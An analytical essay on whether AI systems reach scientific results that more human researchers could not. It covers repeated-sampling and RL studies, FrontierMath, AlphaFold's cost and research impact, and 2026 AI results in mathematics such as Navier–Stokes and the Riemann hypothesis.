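The models Brown and colleagues tested are long out of date, but the pattern in their results is still informative. When they plotted problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. We would expect this if one attempt by a larger model were equivalent to a fixed number of attempts by a smaller one. This is the best evidence here that such a ratio can exist, though only within a family and averaged over a set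 of problems.

Extra attempts did not help Pythia, a family of eight older models, on a set of competitive programming tasks called CodeContests. None of the eight solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a small model from another family, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code, so the models may have failed because they lacked knowledge, not because they were too small.

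Even Pythia's chance of writing the right program was not strictly zero. A monkey typing at random would eventually produce it, which is where the paper's title comes from. But for a program of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take about 10^470 attempts, so many that it no longer matters whether we call the difference one of practice or of principle.

Picking out the right answer was harder than producing it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got the right final answer at least once on 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and on 98.4% in 10,000. (Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.) When Brown and colleagues had to select one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, without knowing which was right, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. An automatic check solves this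 problem for software and formal proofs, but in most of science the check is an experiment.

Weaker researchers cost more than their salaries because they have to run more experiments to make the same discovery. In the draws example, a team of average researchers has to test about 3.5 million ideas to find the breakthrough, while the researcher whose mean is 2 higher has to test 740. At $1,000 a test, that is $3.5 billion for the team and $740,000 for the stronger researcher. Even if AI generated the ideas for free, the team would still have to pay for the tests.

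### Does training add new abilities or only reliability?

We can more easily see what makes one researcher stronger than another if the two start out identical. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program rewards correct answers. They call the model before this training the base model.

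With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved more problems than the base model. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base model caught up and then overtook it on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a large base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but also eventually fell behind.

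Lucky guesses do not explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set that the models could solve. The base model gave a valid argument in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The base model's advantage also appeared in programming, where guesswork almost never passes the tests.

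The training raised the mean of the draws and narrowed their spread. Suppose it raised the mean by 1 standard deviation and cut the spread to 0.6 of what it was. The trained model would then do better on any problem that needs an idea less than 2.5 standard deviations above the old mean, and worse on harder problems. That would help most users but hurt a laboratory that can make thousands of attempts at a single hard problem.

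According to Yue and colleagues, the trained model is a stronger researcher that many copies of a weaker one can replace. They found that one kind of training, learning from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Nvidia's ProRL paper (2025) disputes the general conclusion. After much longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. The dispute was still open in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also claimed that training can take a model beyond what the base model can do. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easy to hard. There is good reason to expect this to help, because a model that learns only from its own successes learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may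 enable it to solve the harder one.

Both sides may be right, since they describe different amounts and kinds of training. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and call for longer training and for tasks where the model interacts with its surroundings over many steps. Their main mathematics experiments also used small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can't score by guessing.

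Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. One run solved 29% of the problems, four runs together solved 39%, and all 32 solved 46%. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50%. It then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed. The 132 failures on each problem rule out a success rate above about 2%, but the rate could still be one in a thousand.

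Adding other developers' models helped less than one might expect. Together, the 127 runs that Epoch AI had on file solved 165 of 290 problems (57%), and the estimated ceiling was 70%. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14. Search most likely gave it obscure results that the other systems lacked, so access to a new source of information helped more than dozens of extra attempts.

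Part of the ceiling may have come from errors in the benchmark, because when the official answer is wrong, correct attempts are marked wrong no matter how many there are. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of them.

Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level math problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in one run, and that all the models tested up to then had together solved 9 of 48. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026.

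The nine problems that earlier models had solved make up at most about a fifth of the corrected set, so most of Astra's score came from problems that none of those models had solved. Epoch AI had proposed in 2025 that solving such problems would be a sign of new capability rather than better reliability. But some of them may have become solvable only when Epoch AI corrected them. OpenAI, which makes Astra, also had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. And the earlier models had made few attempts at Tier 4, so nobody knows how many problems they would have solved in a million attempts.

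The stronger model achieved something that a few more runs of the weaker models would not have. But this only compares AI systems with each other. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and worked out the answers, so the benchmark can't show that AI has gone beyond what people can do.

### Why people are not independent samples

In all of these experiments, each attempt starts from nothing, so it cannot learn from earlier failures or use a promising step from another attempt. Researchers, however, read one another's papers, abandon methods that have failed and build on partial results. In Kortum's model, the whole distribution that researchers draw from can shift when they learn from past work.

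Epoch AI describes a simple case in which a problem takes ten steps and a solver gets each one right half the time. The solver completes the whole problem once in 1,024 tries. A stronger researcher who gets each step right nine times in ten would succeed in 35% of her tries, so she would be worth about 360 of the weaker solvers if they all work alone.

If the weaker solvers can check each step and pass it on once it is right, they need only two tries per step, or twenty in all. The stronger researcher needs about eleven, so she is now worth fewer than two of the weaker solvers.

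A plateau in repeated sampling is therefore weak evidence that a large group of people, or of AI agents that share their notes and check one another's steps, would also get stuck. But cooperation cannot help if nobody in the group can do one of the steps. It also cannot help if nobody can tell a right step from a wrong one until the whole solution is finished, as in some of the problems that Bostrom reserves for quality superintelligence. The World Team met a small example at move 54, when it voted for the losing move despite having a day to think and good advice available.

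## Could more biologists have done what AlphaFold did?

Protein structures are a better test than FrontierMath of whether AI has gone beyond what people can do. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, biologists had measured only a tiny fraction of the structures it could predict, and they could measure more only slowly.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which other molecules, including drugs, can attach to it. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), less than 0.1% of known proteins have a measured shape.

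About three quarters of the structures in their data come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, record how the crystal scatters them, and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern. Most of the rest come from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with a beam of electrons and needs instruments costing millions of dollars. Determining one structure can take months to years. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited about 130,000 different protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

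### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. It searches databases of billions of sequences for related proteins, mostly from other organisms (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). It then lines up their sequences in a table, with one protein in each row and matching positions in each column.

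The table holds clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch tend to change together. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* calls this pattern correlated mutations. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch when the chain folds. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 12, the protein may stop working unless a smaller one appears at position 80. The two columns then vary together across many species, which suggests that the positions are close together in the folded protein even though they are far apart along the chain. Biologists already used such correlations before AlphaFold. The method needs enough related sequences to compare. Its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30, and going beyond 100 adds little.

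The main part of the neural network has 48 blocks. Each block revises the table of related sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, using each table to update the other. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network also updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third.

The last part of the network turns these tables into coordinates. It starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves and rotates each one separately. The links of the chain can break along the way, so every part of the protein can shift at once. The program then feeds its result back in and runs the whole network again.

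Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate structure after every block, which gave 192 structures over four passes. The structures improved steadily after the first few blocks. The prediction for one protein reached its final shape almost at once, while the prediction for a small protein from the Covid-19 virus changed shape several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its predicted position would agree with an experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.76. But Hill and Stein cite Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), who compared about 100 predictions with experiments and found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

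Jumper and colleagues trained a first version of the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018. They used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on three predicted examples for every measured one.

### The 2020 contest

Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are measuring, but have not yet published. The teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements.

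In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best entry. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold's typical error was less than the width of an atom, compared with about two atoms for the next best entry. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold and 92.1 for the second-placed team on the contest's ranking, which adds up results over the targets.

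Contest proteins might have been unusually easy for AlphaFold, so Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative of known structure in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. This test was stricter than it looks because it used whole chains, where one badly placed section throws off the rest.

The contest's history is evidence about what more researchers could have done, because many able people had been working on the problem for a long time before AlphaFold. The contest's main accuracy score runs from 0 to 100, and the assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, when the contest had 146 entries.

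### What would 200 million measured structures cost?

DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and expanded the database to more than 200 million by July 2022. Hill and Stein, citing Sullivan and colleagues (2017), estimate that measuring one structure costs around $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, measuring 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion, about two thirds of what the United States economy produces in a year. If each structure took one researcher one year, the work would take 200 million researcher-years.

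AlphaFold takes about 1.1 minutes on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids. At that rate, 200 million predictions would take about 420 processor-years, or five months on a thousand processors. This estimate leaves out the database searches and assumes one run per protein.

Matching AlphaFold's output by experiment would cost far less than $20 trillion, because many of the 200 million proteins are related. Crystallographers can often use a solved structure as a starting point for another protein if the two share at least 30% of their sequence. Jumper and colleagues grouped 2.4 billion sequences at that threshold and got 345 million groups, of which only 61 million had three or more members. If the proteins in AlphaFold's database cluster the same way, about 5 million measurements would provide one structure for each group with three or more members,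 and those groups would contain at least three quarters of the proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are probably also worse for the remaining proteins, because they have few close relatives.

Determining the structures of human proteins is a much smaller task. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report that decades of experiments had produced structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Humans have roughly 20,000 kinds of protein, so the remaining 83% is equivalent to about 17,000 structures.

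The table compares these tasks at a cost of $100,000 per structure and a rate of about 8,500 structures a year. The rate comes from Hill and Stein's count of 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, which excludes large batches of near-identical ones.

| What biologists would measure | Structures | Cost | Years at the 2017–2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protein in the database | 200 million | $20 trillion | 23,500 |
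| One protein from each larger group | 5 million | $500 billion | 590 |
| Human proteins not yet covered | 17,000 | $1.7 billion | 2 |

These figures are rough. Biologists have probably measured the easier proteins first, so the rest would cost more. Many deposits are new measurements of proteins already solved, so the true rate for new proteins is lower. AlphaFold was also considerably more accurate than older methods that copy from a measured relative, even when a good one was available, so measuring a relative doesn't fully replace a prediction.

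However, the $100,000 pays for a measurement, which is more useful than a prediction. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but biologists often want to know the shape it takes when a drug is attached or at a particular acidity, which an experimenter can measure. Some predictions are also too uncertain to be worth matching with an experiment. If half were too uncertain, the $500 billion would fall to $250 billion.

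*Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work. Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins with known structures at around 100,000. At the same price per structure, measuring them would have cost about $10 billion. A larger team of biologists would have had the same archive, so this cost doesn't change the comparison between them and AlphaFold. But AlphaFold needed the archive, so it could not have replaced structural biologists fifty years ago.

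### What biologists did with the predictions

Human-equivalent cost measures how hard a result would be to reproduce, not how much it is worth. Nobody was going to spend $500 billion on protein structures, and AlphaFold's measured effects on research are much smaller than that sum might suggest.

If predictions were as good as measurements, we would expect biologists to measure less. But Hill and Stein found no decline in the number of new experimental structures up to early 2024. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists were not only finishing old projects. They also barely moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Leading journals went on publishing experimental structures at about the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still find them useful, though biologists may also be reluctant to give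 up work they have trained for.

AlphaFold did change how crystallographers did their experiments. To work out a protein's structure from its X-ray pattern, most start from a similar known structure, which is faster than the alternatives. Before AlphaFold, they used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar structure on record than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, and more than half of the reported starting structures for such proteins were AlphaFold predictions.

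Hill and Stein then looked at research beyond structure measurement. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared those that already had a measured structure with those for which AlphaFold supplied the first one. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold's release. Afterwards, the number of papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 35–40% in 2024. Papers on these proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more plausible that AlphaFold caused the shift.

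This design measures only the difference between the groups. Some of the increase may be research that would otherwise have gone to familiar proteins, so we can't use the difference to estimate how much extra biology AlphaFold produced. The unsolved proteins also started from a very low base, with between a ninth and an eighteenth as many papers each as those in the other group.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) matched papers, researchers and laboratories that drew on AlphaFold with similar ones that drew on other AI advances, other prediction methods or other new techniques in structural biology, and compared how their output changed. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* summarises the results. AlphaFold users deposited 45–49% more experimental structures than the comparison group, and their proteins were less similar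 in shape to known ones. Individual researchers who used AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers and received 8.1% more citations. Laboratories that used it published 5.1% more papers and received 10.4% more citations, and those that used it as part of their methods published 11.5% more papers.

The 45–49% increase among AlphaFold users and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right. After AlphaFold's release, only about 9% of the crystal structures with a reported starting point began from an AlphaFold prediction. If users made up a tenth of the field, an increase of that size among them would raise the total by less than 5%, which would be hard to see in the counts. Some of the increase also probably reflects who the users were, because matching can't remove every difference between laboratories that adopt a new tool early and those that don't. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out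 the study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it and says that the lab kept full control of the method and analysis.

### Isomorphic Labs and drug design

Hill and Stein found no comparable shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether candidate molecules act on particular proteins, and found no significant increase for proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private.

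Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, is trying to use structure prediction to develop medicines. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein, but a chemist also needs to know whether a given molecule will attach to it. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, DNA and RNA. Isomorphic's own system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

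Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The company also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than physical simulation does. If confirmed, the second claim would matter for the comparison with conventional computing, but The Pharma Letter's profile *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

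Isomorphic Labs had 17 candidate molecules in October 2026, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, but it has not named them. As of late November it had not tested any medicine in people, though its head, Demis Hassabis, had said in January that he expected the first human trials to begin by the end of the year. When it announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease but gave no data. The drug company MSD agreed to work with it on cancer drugs the same month, according to Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*. Investors and partners evidently expect a lot, but their money is not evidence that the drugs work.

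Seventeen candidates are also well within the reach of ordinary chemists. David Wainer's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of Schrödinger, a company whose software combines physical simulation with machine learning. The company helped design a psoriasis pill that is now awaiting a decision from the US drug regulator. Wainer argues that most drugs that fail in trials do bind to their targets, but the targets are the wrong ones. Better design would not fix that. So far, drug design does not support the claim that AI can do something that a larger number of chemists could not.

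### Practice or principle?

More biologists could probably have done what AlphaFold did for human proteins. At $100,000 each, the missing structures would cost less than $2 billion, and at five times that price, less than $10 billion. Governments have paid for more expensive scientific projects. Biologists would have failed to measure some human proteins, but AlphaFold doesn't predict all of them well either.

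In practice, more biologists could not have matched AlphaFold's whole database in the same time. DeepMind went from its first contest entry to 200 million predictions in about four years. To measure even the 5 million structures in that time, biologists would have had to work about 150 times as fast as they did. No society could have trained and equipped enough of them to do that, though they might have managed it given a century.

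The argument for a difference in principle is that nobody could predict these structures from sequences alone without AI. Exhaustive search is hopeless because, as Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969, a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. A machine that tried 10^13 of them a second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold without trying every shape, and researchers hoped to simulate the forces that guide them. Jumper and colleagues say that such simulations take too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins, and that the models of the forces are not accurate enough. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts that difficult proteins remained intractable for the contest's first two decades.

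This is good evidence that more people using the older programs would not have matched AlphaFold's predictions. But the test is whether people could have obtained the result by any route, and they could have measured the structures. The exceptions would be proteins whose structures nobody could measure. Hill and Stein mention several reports of structures that experimenters had failed to solve until a prediction gave them a starting point. Even these are weak candidates, because crystallographers had other methods. Before AlphaFold, when a crystal structure had no known relative, they solved it without starting from a similar structure about half the time.

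Having all the protein structures at once can matter more than the price of any one suggests. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues wanted to know how sperm recognise a protein called Bouncer on the surface of zebrafish eggs. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, led them to propose that it joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea. A laboratory might have measured Tmem81's structure for $100,000, but nobody knew that the protein had a role in reproduction. Without the predictions, biologists would have had to measure many other proteins too before they had reason to suspect this one.

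## Do AI results in mathematics go beyond faster searching?

Mathematicians have to find a proof to establish a result, whereas biologists who could not predict a protein's structure could still measure it. Finding a proof takes time, ideas and sometimes a computer, but no laboratory experiments or clinical trials. Mathematics is therefore the best field for asking whether more people would have got the results that AI got. However, once AI has solved a problem, nobody can observe how long people would have taken.

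### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, in graphics and weather forecasting as well as in AI. Take two matrices with two rows and two columns each, one with entries a, b, c, d and the other with e, f, g, h. The school method computes ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and reusing the products. The second entry, for example, becomes

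af + bh = a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This saves nothing by itself, but each of the two products on the right also helps to make up one of the other entries.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then do the same inside each block. Each doubling in size then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns take 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, though the method also requires extra additions. Matrices that are 4 by 4 take 49 multiplications instead of 64.

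In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole multiplication. Each move picks one product and subtracts its contribution, and the game ends when only zeros are left. The number of moves equals the number of multiplications, so a shorter game gives a better method. AlphaTensor learned which moves to try by reinforcement learning. For 4 by 4 matrices it found a method with 47 multiplications, though only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic it reduced the number of multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices from 98 to 96.

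Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. The method they published later that year starts from a working scheme, makes small random changes that keep it correct, and looks for two products that can be merged into one. It uses no machine learning, so it counts as conventional computing.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches among programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the model as material for further changes. (One of its programs recovered 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide, according to Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*.) For matrices, AlphaEvolve improved a program that looks for multiplication methods. The improved program found one that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices of complex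 numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 49 had stood for 56 years among methods that also work on blocks. (Methods with 46 have existed since 1970, but they swap the order of factors, which blocks don't allow.)

Within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues had a 48-multiplication method that doesn't use complex numbers. But they already knew that 48 was possible, so their speed is poor evidence of how soon people would have found such a method without AI. The 5 by 5 case is a fairer comparison, and there AlphaEvolve only matched a record of 93 that Moosbauer and a colleague had set a few months earlier by random search. AI and conventional search seem about equally effective on this kind of problem. The gain from using 48 multiplications instead of 49 is also small, about 2% fewer each time the matrix quadruples in size.

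### Tao's jumping machines

The mathematician Paul Erdős left about 1,100 problems that others have since collected. By March 2026, AI had helped to solve around fifty of them. Terence Tao explained this success in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by pointing out that almost all of the fifty had practically no literature. Typically, Erdős had mentioned the problem once or twice, perhaps a few people had tried it casually, and the solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Erdős died in 1996, so all his problems are at least thirty years old, but their age doesn't mean that people have worked on them much.

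Tao compares open problems to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and cliffs a mile high. AI tools are like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they reach the tops of the lower walls. But they can't jump part of the way, hold on, pull others up and jump again from there, as mathematicians usually do. So a group of people in Tao's mountains, unlike the high jumpers, may get up a wall that none of them could jump.

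Tao said that AI solved any given problem 1% or 2% of the time in systematic tests, although its successes looked amazing to people who saw only those. Three separate attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem had produced minor observations and solutions already in the literature, but no new solution by AI alone. Later results are of the same order. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, or about 3%, in a fixed-budget run. Google DeepMind has reported solutions to nine Erdős problems, also a small part of the list.

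One Erdős problem does not fit the description. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, as Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Specialists had worked on it for decades. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found the solution impressive. But in Li and Litt (2026), *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, a conversation published on 1 September, a week before a much larger claim, he still described current models as good at laborious calculations and combining known techniques, but weak at building theories.

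### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they come down to

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

together with the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side adds up the forces on it. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a rough sense. Whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth remained open, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two of the four routes to the prize allow an outside force and ask for a proof that the flow can break down.

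If the Navier–Stokes equations may include an external force f, anyone can construct a solution whose speed becomes infinite by choosing a flow that blows up, putting it into the equations, and calling whatever is left over f. The hard part is keeping f smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches thin, faster and faster. The terms of the equations grow without limit but cancel so exactly that f stays smooth.

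OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Its staff gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, the breakdown of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, added the Euler solution to their instructions, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. The Euler solution looks very like the kind of handhold that Tao had found lacking in March, though people chose the easier problems and decided when to pass results on.

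Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years for one person. But the agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on the way to the proof. That is roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person writing a thousand words an hour almost 50,000 working years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred because nobody knows how much human work an agent's hour or word equals. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

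Mathematicians may already have been close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, of the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, said everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Hours before OpenAI released its result, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They used a method for constructing breakdowns that was inspired by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao thought the method did not seem far from Navier–Stokes, according to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*.

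*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on the work and had used AI models extensively. So even this case doesn't compare AI with people working alone. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out some help from de-identified data, and later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. If the proof did draw on their drafts, it would owe more to people than OpenAI's account suggests.

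### The October release

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Understanding AI counts 706 results in them, while Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine counts 377 and says most came from a single prompt. Because people gave the model so little guidance, these results are better evidence of what it can do alone than the Navier–Stokes result is. They are poor evidence of how often it succeeds unless we also know how many problems it tried. A list this long will also mix famous questions with ones that perhaps a dozen people had read.

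Later that month OpenAI announced three more results, which the Hindustan Times describes in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. One extends from three dimensions to any number the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. Another refutes a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both so experts could begin to study it.

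The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Institute's problem asks for proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he says he believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

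This is the nearest thing in mathematics to an estimate of how much human work an AI result would have taken. Ten people for ten years is a hundred researcher-years, which universities could easily pay for. But they would have had trouble finding the people, because mathematicians of Balaban's ability are rare and most would rather spend a decade on their own work. Witten's figure is also a guess, made after the result was known. If it is even roughly right, AI finished a job that people had left half done.

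### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in this estimate to the zeroes of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeroes, apart from a regular series called the trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the primes stray from the estimate as little as possible, as the Hindustan Times explains in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

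Checking more zeroes with conventional computing could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the zeta function has infinitely many, though finding a single zero off the critical line would refute it. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of the zeroes lie on the line.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. They built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed √X transformations,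 so a sum of length one million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to the right setting, and Claude then surpassed him. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff reproduces in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. In March, Tao had said he could imagine clever people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools.

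Five weeks before the announcement, he said that proving the hypothesis would need something beyond current AI and might take until 2050, as thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a partial result from its model, and ends with the full proof on 16 November. A mathematician working with another company's model went from that partial result to the full proof in six weeks. Tao's complaint about partial progress was fair when he made it, but it no longer holds in general.

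### What a computer check establishes

Most of these claims rest on Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the steps before it. If one doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof. An AI system can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts without harm, as long as one attempt passes.

A file that passes can still be misleading. Torres lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asks about any such file: whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

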